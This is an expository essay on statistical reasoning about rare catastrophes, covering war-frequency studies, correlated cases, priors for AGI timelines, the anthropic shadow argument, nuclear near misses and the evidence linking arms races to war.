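Clauset (2019) describes the simplest version of the test in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*. He kept the year in which each war began, replaced its death toll with one drawn at random from the whole list, and repeated this many times. Of these artificial histories, 62 percent contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. A long peace is therefore common even when the risk of a large war never changes.

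The reason is that wars vary so much in size. In Clauset's fitted curve for the larger wars, a war with ten times the deaths is only about 3.4 times as rare. Very large wars are therefore rare enough to leave long gaps, but we should still expect them. *Forecasting: theory and practice*, a 2020 review, cites Cirillo and Taleb for a similar conclusion, that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically".

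The 62 percent is the chance that such a stretch would turn up anywhere in 181 years. For 1940 to 2003 alone, assuming large wars kept arriving at the earlier rate, we should expect about ten, and the chance of five or fewer is roughly 5 percent. But that figure makes the peace look too surprising, because people chose the starting date after seeing what followed, a choice that Clauset's calculation allows for.

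He also calculated how long the post-war pattern would have to continue before fewer than 5 percent of his simulated histories were as peaceful. In the 2018 paper, the answer is at least another 100 to 140 years. Even if there were no large wars after 2003, that time would be only a few decades shorter. Clauset accepts that something may have changed after 1945, but concludes that any change can't have been dramatic. He told Nautilus that a model with information on who fought, where and why might shorten the time somewhat.

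Several statisticians reached a different answer by changing the test or the data. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, searched the same set of wars for the point when the distribution of deaths most probably changed. They modelled the full range of war sizes, whereas earlier work had concentrated on the largest wars, and found that 1950 was the most likely date. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, also found a change around 1950, along with others around 1910, the 1830s and 1994.

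Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, used the beta update described above. For each possible turning point, he built a prior from the earlier wars, setting a to the number of wars above a given size and b to the number below it, and then updated it on the later wars. With raw death tolls, the average probability of a decline never rose above 37 percent. When he divided deaths by world population, the average probability passed 66 percent for a turning point in 1940 and stayed above that for later turning points.

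So the answer depends partly on whether to adjust for population. Adjusting makes sense for estimating a person's risk of dying in battle. Clauset objects that the world's population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always produces an apparent decline. He adds that adjusting implies that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. The raw numbers seem more relevant for a strategist worried about a war that kills tens of millions.

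The most serious reply, *After the Hemoclysm* by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, concerns the data. It points out that for the nineteenth century Clauset's source includes only wars between states that Britain or France recognised. The source therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa from 1816 to 1913, which makes the century before the world wars look too peaceful. The paper instead uses Project Mars, a list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. At the rate before 1950, about 82 wars would be expected from 1951 to 2011. There were 49, and the probability of so few at that rate is below 1 in 10,000.

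The evidence of a decline weakens as the wars get bigger. For wars above the median size, the corresponding probability is a little over 3 percent, and for the largest quarter Spagat and colleagues found no good evidence of a decline. But they also calculated that, even for wars above the median size, their test would miss a 30 percent fall in frequency more than half the time. With a test this weak, failing to find a change is poor evidence that there wasn't one. The same applies to Clauset's result, which covers only five large post-war cases.

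Conventional wars have probably become less frequent, but nobody can yet tell whether the risk of the very largest wars has fallen. Nor do any of these tests isolate the effect of nuclear deterrence. *Great Power Warfare and the Decline of War Question* (2025) traces wars among the great powers of Western Europe back to 1495 and finds that they had been growing rarer since well before 1945. If so, part of the long peace may have begun before nuclear weapons existed.

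### Cases that share a cause

All these calculations treat cases as independent, but one war often leads to another. Fagan and colleagues ask whether the two world wars should count as separate events or as the most active periods of a single conflict, which might also include the Russian civil war and Japan's invasion of Manchuria.

Survey researchers have a formula for this problem, because people in the same household tend to give similar answers. If the outcomes of any two cases have a correlation of ρ, then n cases carry about as much information as

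n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective number of cases. A correlation of 0 leaves all n, and a correlation of 1 leaves a single case.

| Correlation between cases | 16 cases are worth | 100 cases are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

If the sixteen rivalries have a correlation of 0.3, they provide about as much information as three independent cases. Treating them as 2.9 cases, with the same 75 percent share of wars, widens the 95 percent interval from 50–90 percent to about 23–95 percent. Finding more cases with the same correlation would barely help, because a thousand of them would provide only as much information as about 3.3 independent cases.

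The correlation of 0.3 is an illustration, and sixteen cases are too few to estimate the real figure. The formula also assumes that every pair of cases is equally correlated, which understates how much the cases tell us if each is linked to only a few others. For example, merging Allison's two cases from the Second World War gives 11 wars in 15 rivalries and lowers Laplace's estimate only from 72 to 71 percent.

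A cause that affects every case is a bigger problem. Suppose most of the rivalries ended in war because rulers of the time regarded war as a normal tool of policy. A forecaster living then could use all sixteen cases, because rulers in the next rivalry would regard war the same way. For a forecaster today, the sixteen cases are closer to a single observation of what happens when rulers hold that view. Similarly, the 81 years without nuclear use are much better evidence about the arrangements that held during those years than about what would happen if AI made it possible to find and destroy hidden missiles.

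### Borrowing from related classes

Earlier, dividing Allison's list in different ways gave rates of war from zero to 90 percent. A forecaster could ignore the divisions and use 75 percent for every class, or treat each class separately and accept a rate of zero from two cases. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each class's rate towards the overall rate. The rates for small classes move furthest because those classes have the least evidence.

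In its simplest form, the estimate for a class with s wars in n cases is

(s + k × m)/(n + k),

where m is the overall rate and k is the number of imaginary cases that the overall pattern is worth. This is the beta update again, with a prior taken from the other classes instead of from ignorance. The table uses 75 percent for m and two invented values of k.

| Class | Raw rate | k = 4 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
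| After 1945 (0 of 2) | 0% | 50% | 68% |
| Domain at least partly global (4 of 7) | 57% | 64% | 70% |
| Domain purely regional (8 of 9) | 89% | 85% | 79% |

The gap between global and regional rivalries shrinks from 32 points to 21 when k is 4, and to 9 when k is 20. The more the classes differ, the lower k should be. With two or three classes, choosing k is mostly a matter of judgement, but with dozens, a statistician can estimate it by checking whether the class rates vary more than chance would explain, or use a full model to estimate k, m and the class rates together.

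For the rivalries after 1945, k should be very low if nuclear weapons changed how great powers behave, and high if they didn't. Partial pooling makes each side state how much weight it thinks the older cases deserve, and shows what follows from that weight, but it doesn't settle their disagreement over reference classes.

### Forecasting AI from years of failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used rules like Laplace's to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who heard each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that AGI had not arrived.

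Applied directly to the 64 years of failure up to 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20 percent chance by 2036. But it also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. Davidson thought this absurd, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed right away.

The answer also depended on the starting date. The chance by 2036 fell to 7 percent if he counted failures from 1800 instead of 1956, and rose to 43 percent if he counted from 2000, around when he thought computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. Different definitions of a trial gave chances from 14 to 71 percent.

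Davidson replaced the 50 percent with a first-trial probability based on reference classes, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He called the result a semi-informative prior. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, and the prior has the weight of one imaginary success, then after n failures the chance on the next trial is 1/(N + n). He favoured a first-trial probability of about 1/300, with each year as a trial, which 64 failures reduce only to 1/364. The long failure to build AGI was therefore weak evidence that it wouldn't arrive soon, just as 81 years without nuclear war barely change the estimate of an analyst who already thought it very unlikely.

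He also tried measuring trials by research effort instead of by the calendar. In one version a trial was a fixed percentage increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and in another it was a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems. The table gives his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036. In the first three columns of results, he counts from 1956.

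| Trial measured by | Low (1/1000) | Central (1/300) | High (1/100) | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researchers' work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Once the first-trial probability was reasonable, the starting date mattered much less. When each calendar year counted as a trial, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raised the high estimate only from 9 to 12 percent. The definition of a trial still mattered a good deal. Davidson expected the number of researchers and the amount of computing power to grow quickly, so defining trials by either one would put many more of them before 2036. The first-trial probability mattered most, and he thought his arguments for its value were all fairly weak. His weighted average was 8 percent by 2036, and other plausible choices gave results from 1 to 18 percent.

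Davidson meant this as a starting point for people to update on other evidence, and he listed the framework's omissions himself. The main omission is evidence of how close AI systems have come to AGI, which by 2026 was most of the evidence available to forecasters. The framework considers only whether AGI has arrived, so a trial that brings enormous progress but stops just short of AGI counts as a failure and lowers the estimated chance of success on the next trial.

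## Reading past survival as evidence of safety

People who look back on the Cold War will always find that humanity survived it, however dangerous it was, because if a nuclear war had killed everyone in 1962, nobody would be left to look back. Some writers conclude that survival is no evidence that the risk was low. If they are right, the estimates based on 81 years without nuclear use are too low. Better archives can help when historians have overlooked an abandoned weapon, but they couldn't fix this problem, because extinction would leave nobody to search them.

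### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) named the problem. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could observe because they would have left no observers. The paper is about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, whose risks scientists estimate from how often they have happened. It argues that this method systematically underestimates the risk of any catastrophe that destroys observers.

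Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had made a similar argument about events that would sterilise a whole planet. They say that life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years gives "a false sense of security" about how rare such events are. Even if a typical region of space were sterilised every 10,000 years, any observers would still find themselves on a planet that had been lucky so far.

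They therefore looked for evidence that doesn't depend on Earth's survival. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in 4.6 billion years, and people on Earth could have noticed if one had. This evidence doesn't help with vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything without warning. They used the date of Earth's formation to estimate that risk. If vacuum decay were common, most civilisations would arise on planets that formed early, but Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They conclude, with 99.9 percent confidence, that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a given planet no more than about once in a billion years. They add that this limit doesn't apply to disasters people cause, such as nuclear war.

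### Thomas's supervolcano

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks no such detour is necessary. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he imagines a planet where a supervolcano has probability P of erupting before each generation, and life has probability Q of surviving each eruption. Jack, who belongs to the nth generation, knows Q and wants to estimate P. He finds traces of k eruptions that life survived.

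Each quiet generation contributes 1 − P to the probability of this history, and each survived eruption contributes P × Q. Multiplying them gives

(PQ)ᵏ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = Qᵏ × Pᵏ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Qᵏ is the same for every value of P that Jack is considering, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The rest of the expression is the formula used earlier for counting wars among rivalries, which is highest when P equals k/n. Jack should therefore estimate the risk from the observed frequency, k/n, however deadly the eruptions are.

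Suppose that n is 100, k is 10 and Q is 0.5. The observed frequency is 0.10, but there is a tempting argument for a higher estimate. Survivors tend to come from histories with unusually few eruptions. Among the histories in which life survives, the average share of generations with an eruption is

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ).

This equals 0.10 when P is about 0.18, so if we take survival as given, that value of P best explains ten eruptions.

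The mistake is to take survival for granted, because it is much less likely at 0.18 than at 0.10.

| Chance of an eruption, P | Chance that life survives 100 generations | Chance of exactly 10 eruptions, if life survives | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.0% | 0.02% | 0.0016% |
| 0.10 | 0.59% | 2.2% | 0.013% |
| 0.18 | 0.007% | 13% | 0.001% |

Given survival, ten eruptions are about six times as likely if P is 0.18 as if it is 0.10. But survival is about 80 times as likely if P is 0.10. Together, the two facts favour 0.10 by about 13 to 1, and no other value fits the evidence better than 0.10.

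Ćirković and colleagues say that when P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, the true probability is 5.5 times the initial estimate. Thomas explains that if Jack already knew that P was 0.5, he should expect to find eruptions in only about one generation in eleven, and 0.5 is 5.5 times one eleventh. But finding eruptions in one generation in eleven doesn't mean Jack should believe P is 0.5. Thomas calls that inference base-rate neglect, the error of considering the latest evidence while ignoring how probable each hypothesis was before it.

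If every eruption is fatal, Jack can only find a record with no eruptions. He should still think eruptions are rare, because there would probably be no nth generation if they were common. The likelihood is (1 − P)ⁿ, the same expression applied earlier to years without nuclear use. If Thomas is right, the nuclear estimates need no correction, even if any nuclear war would have killed everyone.

Thomas applies the same argument to Tegmark and Bostrom. Their method shows, at 95 percent confidence, that the average time between sterilising events is at least 2.5 billion years. Counting the time since the Big Bang without vacuum decay would have given 4.5 billion. Their limit is weaker because they set aside the evidence from survival.

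### What people can learn from their own existence

Defenders of the anthropic shadow often compare survivors to a fishing net. A net with six-inch holes catches no small fish, so an angler using one learns nothing about how many small fish are in the pond. Thomas replies that this is true only if the size of the holes doesn't depend on which fish are in the pond. If someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes would be good evidence that there were no small ones.

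He makes a similar point about diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet will find that none has died of a heart attack, which is no evidence that the diet is healthy. If the researcher had instead randomly chosen ten young people on the diet and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence.

To decide which researcher Jack resembles, Thomas introduces Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill can study Earth's history and would have been around to notice a fatal eruption, so she should clearly use the observed frequency. Jack and Jill can share everything they know about Earth, Mars and each other. They then differ only in knowing which of them they are, and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect anyone's estimate of volcanic risk. What Jack should believe depends on the evidence he has, even though he couldn't have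 observed a fatal eruption.

Stuart Armstrong, who writes about AI and probability, asked seven people at or around an effective altruism conference whether surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous. In *Anthropics made easy?*, he reports that five got it wrong, and that he had only recently realised the answer was yes. He thinks people confuse two probabilities. Given that we are here to discuss the Cold War, the probability that humanity survived it is 1, however dangerous it was. But he was asking about the probability that the Cold War was safe, given that humanity survived.

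Ignoring past survival as evidence can lead to worse decisions. Suppose two ferries look identical, but one sinks on 99 crossings out of 100 and the other on only one. A passenger who chose at random and arrived safely should go home on the same ferry, even though she could never have observed her own drowning. This gives her a 98 percent chance of arriving. If she ignored her survival and tossed a coin to choose a ferry, her chance would be 50 percent.

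Philosophers still disagree about how people should reason from the fact that they exist. Jessica Taylor sets out the two best-known rules in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if someone first picked a universe according to its prior probability, then picked them at random from its observers. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), universes with more observers are more likely to be picked.

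SSA and SIA give different odds on how long humanity will last. Suppose there will be either a billion humans in total or a trillion, with equal prior probability, and you learn that you are among the first billion. Under SSA, you were certain to be among them if the total is a billion, but had only a 1 in 1,000 chance if it is a trillion. The odds are therefore 1,000 to 1 in favour of the shorter future, which is known as the doomsday argument. SIA starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the larger population, which cancels this effect and leaves the two futures equally likely.

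But the two rules agree about the Cold War in Taylor's example, which has only one inhabited planet. In the example, the Cold War is equally likely beforehand to have a 99 percent or a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. The chance of survival is therefore 1 percent in the dangerous world and 90 percent in the safer one. Both rules favour the safer world by 90 to 1, because all the histories with survivors have the same total population.

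The anthropic shadow can return if there are many inhabited planets and people compare themselves only with survivors. The table extends Taylor's example to a universe with a vast number of planets, all facing the same level of risk. As in the original, a billion people live on each planet before its Cold War, and another billion live afterwards if the planet survives.

| Rule | Odds for low risk, one planet | Odds for low risk, many planets |
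|---|---|---|
| SIA | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| SSA, sampling from everyone | 90 to 1 | 48 to 1 |
| SSA, sampling only from people born after a Cold War | 90 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

In the bottom right cell, survival is no evidence. With enough planets, some will survive even if the risk is high, and everyone in the sample lives on a surviving planet. *Nuclear fine tuning* reaches a similar conclusion from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome occurs in some branch of reality. It argues that a long history of close calls makes nuclear catastrophe more credible.

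Sampling only from survivors, which makes survival uninformative, seems hard to justify because the same reasoning would make almost any other evidence uninformative too. In a large enough universe, someone will toss a fair coin and get a thousand tails in a row. If a person who had just seen a thousand tails compared herself only with others who had seen the same, she could never conclude that her coin was biased.

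Thomas prefers not to rely on either assumption. He thinks people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, and not worry much about what they should believe if they had no idea who they were. He acknowledges this will be controversial. Someone who rejects it may have to treat even an ordinary coin differently if the toss affects how many people will ever exist.

Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, offers another defence of the anthropic shadow. He imagines a catastrophe that has an even chance of sterilising any Earth-like planet every 100 million years. Earth's chance of lasting 4.5 billion years would then be about 1 in 35 trillion. Under SIA, we should expect to live in a safer universe than this, but Turchin answers that all habitable planets may share a baseline level of danger. If so, Earth may be like an overinflated balloon, and a small human action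 could set off a disaster that only luck has prevented.

This could be true, but the evidence for it would have to come from physics or climate science. Strong evidence that Earth-like planets rarely stay habitable would justify a high prior for the danger. A long record without disaster would still be evidence of safety, but it might not outweigh that prior.

### Nuclear war would leave witnesses

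The anthropic shadow is even less of a problem for nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would leave many people alive. In *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013), Jeff Kaufman points out that a war between the superpowers would have killed billions but not everyone. He argues that any selection effect depends on how today's population compares with what it would have been after a war.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a nuclear war since 1945 was either 90 percent or 10 percent. Without any selection effect, the absence of war favours the lower figure by 9 to 1. The assumptions most favourable to the anthropic shadow are that there are many planets and that the sample is drawn only from people alive today. Under those assumptions, the ratio is about 5 to 1 if a war would have halved today's population, and just under 2 to 1 if it would have left only a tenth as many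 people. It falls to 1 to 1 only if a war would have left nobody.

Taylor passes on a related point from Michael Vassar. If nuclear wars were common but rarely killed everyone, most people living after the invention of nuclear weapons would have such wars in their past. Ours contains only the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when just one country had the bomb. So even people who accept the anthropic shadow have some reason to think nuclear wars aren't very common.

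### How much near misses add

Survivors can also study the occasions when war nearly broke out. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the cryptographer Martin Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means war. Every toss so far has come up tails, but he thinks we can learn more by asking whether the coin ever teetered on its edge.

He illustrates this with the Concorde, which had no fatal accidents before July 2000 and so looked perfectly safe. But its tyres failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures punctured a fuel tank. In the fatal crash, a tyre burst, a tank ruptured, the fuel caught fire and the plane went down. Engineers could have seen the danger before the crash by studying how often tyres failed and punctured tanks.

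Hellman applies the same method to nuclear war and estimates a risk of about 1 percent a year. His most dramatic evidence comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis. President Kennedy later put the odds of war between one in three and even. During the crisis, American destroyers attacked Soviet submarines without knowing that they carried nuclear torpedoes. According to one account, a Soviet captain ordered his crew to arm a torpedo and another officer talked him out of it. Hellman thinks 25 percent is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the crew would have used it, since one of the two officers wanted to.

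That number is very uncertain. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites another account in which the captain never came close to launching the weapon. Hellman reasons similarly about a dispute at Pristina airport in 1999, when a British general refused an American general's order that might have led to combat with Russian troops. Because one of the two generals was willing to take the risk, Hellman suggests 50 percent as a first estimate of the chance that the British general would have agreed. But with a uniform prior, one case out of two gives a 95 percent interval from about 9 to 91 percent.

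Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war, but they decline to estimate how close each one came, because experts disagree. Some argue that many of the incidents came very close, while others say that no incident since the Second World War has. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that nuclear use was even remotely plausible in only a handful of crises, and that forecasters would need many more wars and near misses to test their estimates.

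The next table assumes 60 independent near misses over 81 years, each with the same chance of leading to nuclear war, and shows how much depends on that chance.

| Chance that each near miss escalates | Chance that none of the 60 does | Implied risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 55% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 5% | 4% |
| 25% | 1 in 31 million | 19% |

The absence of war almost rules out an average risk as high as 25 percent per incident, although one or two incidents could have been that dangerous. As with the yearly estimates, it barely helps us choose between low figures such as 0.1 and 1 percent.

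Counting near misses without judging how close they came adds almost nothing to an estimate of annual risk. Laplace's rule gives each of the 60 near misses a 1 in 62 chance of escalating, or about 1.2 percent a year. Counting only the 81 years without nuclear use gives the same estimate. If there had been 120 near misses, the estimated chance per incident would be about half as large, and the annual risk would still be 1.2 percent.

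Secret incidents could still change the estimate if they came closer to war than the known ones. A commenter on the forum post *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* notes that the United States generally declassifies documents after 25 years, while other countries are less open. The worst incidents elsewhere may therefore be missing from the list.

In *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, Turchin takes a ratio from other fields, where there are about 100 close calls for every disaster. He assumes that there were many more nuclear near misses than we know about, and concludes that humanity was very lucky to avoid a war. With 60 near misses, his ratio would give a 55 percent chance of avoiding war, so survival would not have required much luck. With 500, the chance would be under 1 percent. But if there were 500 and none led to war, a more likely explanation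 than luck is that nuclear near misses escalate less often than close calls in those other fields, perhaps because officers take more care with nuclear weapons.

People can also become overconfident after a lucky escape for reasons unrelated to the anthropic shadow. Benoît Pelopidas, a scholar of nuclear weapons, warns in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that people overestimate how well leaders can control nuclear crises and fail to learn from past ones. Suppose an adviser thought a crisis like the one over Cuba was equally likely to carry a one in three or a one in 100 chance of war. After one such crisis ended peacefully, the adviser should put the probability of the lower risk at only about 60 percent. An adviser who became certain that leaders can manage such crises would be overestimating the strength of the evidence, and Jill could make the same mistake while watching from Mars.

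## Comparing cases to find a cause: the evidence on arms races

A government deciding whether to slow down in an arms race needs to know whether races cause wars. If they do, slowing down makes war less likely, but if states race because they already expect a war, slowing down could mean losing it. Even a perfect count of past races and wars would look the same either way, so researchers compare cases where the suspected cause was present with cases where it was absent.

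### Mill's methods

The philosopher John Stuart Mill described the classic ways of comparing cases in *A System of Logic* (1843). In his method of agreement, a researcher collects cases with the same outcome and looks for the one circumstance they share. If the two world wars began in very different conditions but both followed arms races, the method points to the races as the cause. In his method of difference, the researcher finds two cases with different outcomes that were alike in every circumstance but one. That circumstance is then the cause, or an indispensable part of it.

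The method of difference works best in a laboratory, where researchers can add or remove the suspected cause and leave everything else alone. Historians can't do that. Britain and Germany fought in 1914 after a naval race, while the United States and the Soviet Union raced for decades without a war, but the two rivalries also differ in their weapons, alliances and geography. Sekhon explains in *Quality Meets Quantity* that historians who say they are using the method of difference are usually applying the method of agreement twice. They look for something all the wars share, then check that the peaceful cases lack it. Mill considered this much weaker than the method of difference. He also thought it ludicrous to apply such reasoning to "the affairs of nations", as when people ask how something could have made one country rich when another had prospered without it.

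Lieberson (1991), in *Small N's and big conclusions*, lists four assumptions that researchers need when they apply Mill's methods to a few cases:

- The cause always produces the outcome. A single race that ended peacefully, such as the Soviet-American one, would otherwise prove nothing.
- Nobody has measured anything wrongly. With four or five cases, one mistake about whether two states were racing can reverse the conclusion.
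- The outcome has only one cause. Otherwise, wars that began without a race wouldn't clear races of blame for the others.
- Causes don't interact. If races are dangerous only between old enemies, a comparison of friendly states will miss the danger.

Lieberson says these assumptions are normally inappropriate for social processes, and all four fail somewhere in the research on arms races.

There are also too few cases for the number of possible causes. Suppose five yes-or-no factors might affect whether a rivalry ends in war: an arms race, nuclear weapons, a disputed border, opposing alliances and a recent revolution. They can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 ways, and Allison's sixteen rivalries cover at most half of them. With ten factors, there would be 1,024 combinations.

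Even if a given combination of factors always led to the same outcome, there would be 2³² possible rules linking combinations to outcomes, or about 4.3 billion. Sixteen cases, each with a different combination, would rule out most of them but leave 2¹⁶, or 65,536. For any combination that hasn't occurred yet, half of the remaining rules predict war and half predict peace. A researcher can only make a forecast by assuming something about how the factors work, such as Lieberson's assumption of no interaction, which here means that a race adds the same danger whatever the other four factors are.

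### Three revolutions and seven defeats

Theda Skocpol used Mill's methods in *States and Social Revolutions*, a study of France, Russia and China. She argued that pressure from abroad, such as defeat in war or the threat of invasion, helped cause nearly every revolutionary crisis. Geddes objected that many countries had faced equally serious threats without a revolution. Skocpol had contrasting cases for her claims about peasants and landowners, but not for her claim about foreign pressure.

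Geddes looked for such cases in nine Latin American countries whose social structure fitted Skocpol's theory. She counted a country as threatened if it lost a war and was also invaded or lost territory, and she allowed 20 years for a revolution to follow.

| Was there a serious defeat? | A revolution followed | No revolution followed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Bolivia, whose 1952 revolution came 17 years after it lost a war | Bolivia in 1839, 1883 and 1903; Mexico in 1848; Paraguay in 1869; Peru in 1839 and 1883 |
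| No, or more than 20 years earlier | Nicaragua in 1979; Mexico in 1910 | All others |

Geddes concluded that Skocpol would have reached a different view if she had studied more countries, because seven defeats did not lead to revolution and two revolutions happened without a serious threat. That conclusion follows if Skocpol meant that serious threats always lead to revolution, or that revolutions never happen without them. But Sekhon points out that a cause may only make an outcome more likely. Testing for such a cause requires comparing how often revolutions follow defeats with how often they happen otherwise.

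Mill had made the same point about the weather. Westerly winds blow about twice as often as easterly ones in England, so if it rains twice as often in a westerly wind as in an easterly one, the wind's direction needn't have anything to do with the rain.

One of the eight defeats led to a revolution. The rate of revolution without a defeat depends on how many cases belong in the "all others" cell, which Geddes hadn't counted. Sekhon counts every 20 years with neither a defeat nor a revolution as one case. The four countries that appear nowhere else in the table have about 34 such periods, which makes the rate 2 in 36, or 1 in 18. All nine countries have about 67, which makes it roughly 1 in 34. Revolutions were therefore roughly two to four times as common after a defeat as without one.

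So Geddes's own data slightly support Skocpol's argument, but only because of Bolivia. If the 1952 revolution there had little to do with a defeat 17 years earlier, the rate of revolution after a defeat falls to zero. Chance could also easily explain the difference. If three revolutions fell at random among the 44 cases in the smaller count, at least one would follow a defeat 46 percent of the time. Sekhon doesn't claim that the difference is statistically significant, and he agrees with Geddes that Skocpol chose her cases badly.

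He also warns that a real difference in rates might not show that foreign threats cause revolutions. A weak state may be more likely both to attract invaders and to collapse from within, so its revolution might have happened even without a foreign threat. Researchers who study arms races have struggled with the same problem for more than forty years.

### Wallace's 23 wars

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published a comparison that seemed to show how dangerous arms races are. He examined 99 serious disputes between major powers, each involving at least a threat of force. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 (82 percent) became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71 (4 percent).

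Wallace compared the right rates, and they differed enormously. The problem was how he decided what counted as an arms race or a dispute.

Wallace fitted a smooth curve to each state's military spending before the dispute, took the rate of growth at the end of the curve, and multiplied the two states' rates together. He counted a high score as an arms race. But multiplying the rates can also give a high score to a build-up by one side. Two states that each increase spending by 10 percent a year score 100, and so does a pair in which one state's spending grows by 50 percent and the other's by 2 percent. Paul Diehl tried to repeat the study and couldn't reproduce Wallace's scores.

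Erich Weede and other critics objected that Wallace had split disputes involving many states into pairs. As a world war drew in more states, each pair of opponents could become a separate case, so a few decisions in the summer of 1914 could add several wars to the total. The two world wars supplied most of his evidence, which included the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the war was nearly over. By the formula for linked cases used earlier, 28 disputes with a correlation of 0.3 provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones.

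The political scientist James Morrow, in a passage reproduced in *Literature Review* (2011), describes a problem that better coding wouldn't fix. Wallace started from disputes and looked back for races, so he missed any race that never led to a serious dispute. If some races made both sides cautious enough to avoid one, they wouldn't be in his data. He could test only what Morrow calls the tinderbox hypothesis, that once a dispute has begun, an earlier race makes it more likely to become a war. Even if Wallace had measured everything perfectly, the 82 percent would be the share of disputes after a race that became wars, which doesn't tell us how often races lead to war.

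### Diehl and Sample repeat the test

Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. He required both states to be building up their forces and didn't split large disputes into pairs of states. This left 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up, and 3 of them became wars. Nearly 77 percent of the wars in his data had no arms competition beforehand. Mike Horn, using different thresholds and the same data as Wallace, found higher rates, with at most 9 of 15 six-year races and 6 of 13 twelve-year races ending in war.

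Diehl's finding that 77 percent of wars began without a mutual build-up is weak evidence that arms races are harmless, because it mostly reflects how rare they were. Most car accidents similarly involve sober drivers, because most drivers are sober. It is more useful to compare how often disputes became wars, which was 25 percent of the time after a mutual build-up and roughly 13 percent without one.

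Diehl saw no real relationship, and luck could explain a gap of this size. If races made no difference, three or more of the wars would still fall among those 12 disputes about a quarter of the time. But with a uniform prior, 3 wars in 12 disputes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 9 to 54 percent. His study is therefore good evidence against Wallace's 82 percent, but it does little to show that races have no effect.

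Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the argument by applying both Diehl's and Horn's measures of a race to several sets of disputes. She found a positive and statistically significant link between races and escalation with every combination, and it remained when she removed the disputed pairs from the world wars. The largest of these comparisons using Diehl's measure included 53 disputes after a race instead of 12.

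| Study | Became wars after a race | Became wars without a race |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | about 13% |
| Sample, with Diehl's measure | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Sample found almost the same rate of war after arms races as Diehl did. She could be much more confident that arms races and wars were linked, mainly because she had more cases.

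She also found that many races that Wallace and Diehl had coded as peaceful were between countries that fought each other within five years. As with the deterrence crises, a researcher who stops watching too early can mistake a delayed war for peace. But a longer window also gives unrelated causes more time to start a war, so the researcher has to use the same window for states that weren't racing.

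Sample's figures make the tinderbox hypothesis plausible, but they don't support the claim that arms races end in war, because about three-quarters of the disputes that followed a race ended without one.

Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, addressed the omission of peaceful arms races. They listed races from 1816 to 1993 between strategic rivals, meaning states whose leaders regard each other as threatening competitors. They did so without considering whether a dispute had followed, so the list would include a race that deterred both sides. Racing rivals had more disputes and more wars than other rivals, whereas they should have had fewer disputes if deterrence were the main effect.

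Still, arms races precede only a minority of wars. In Gibler and colleagues' data, an arms race came before 13 of 79 wars. Lewis Fry Richardson had earlier found that historians mentioned arms races in connection with only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. Ending every arms race would therefore leave most causes of war in place, even if races are as dangerous as Sample's figures suggest.

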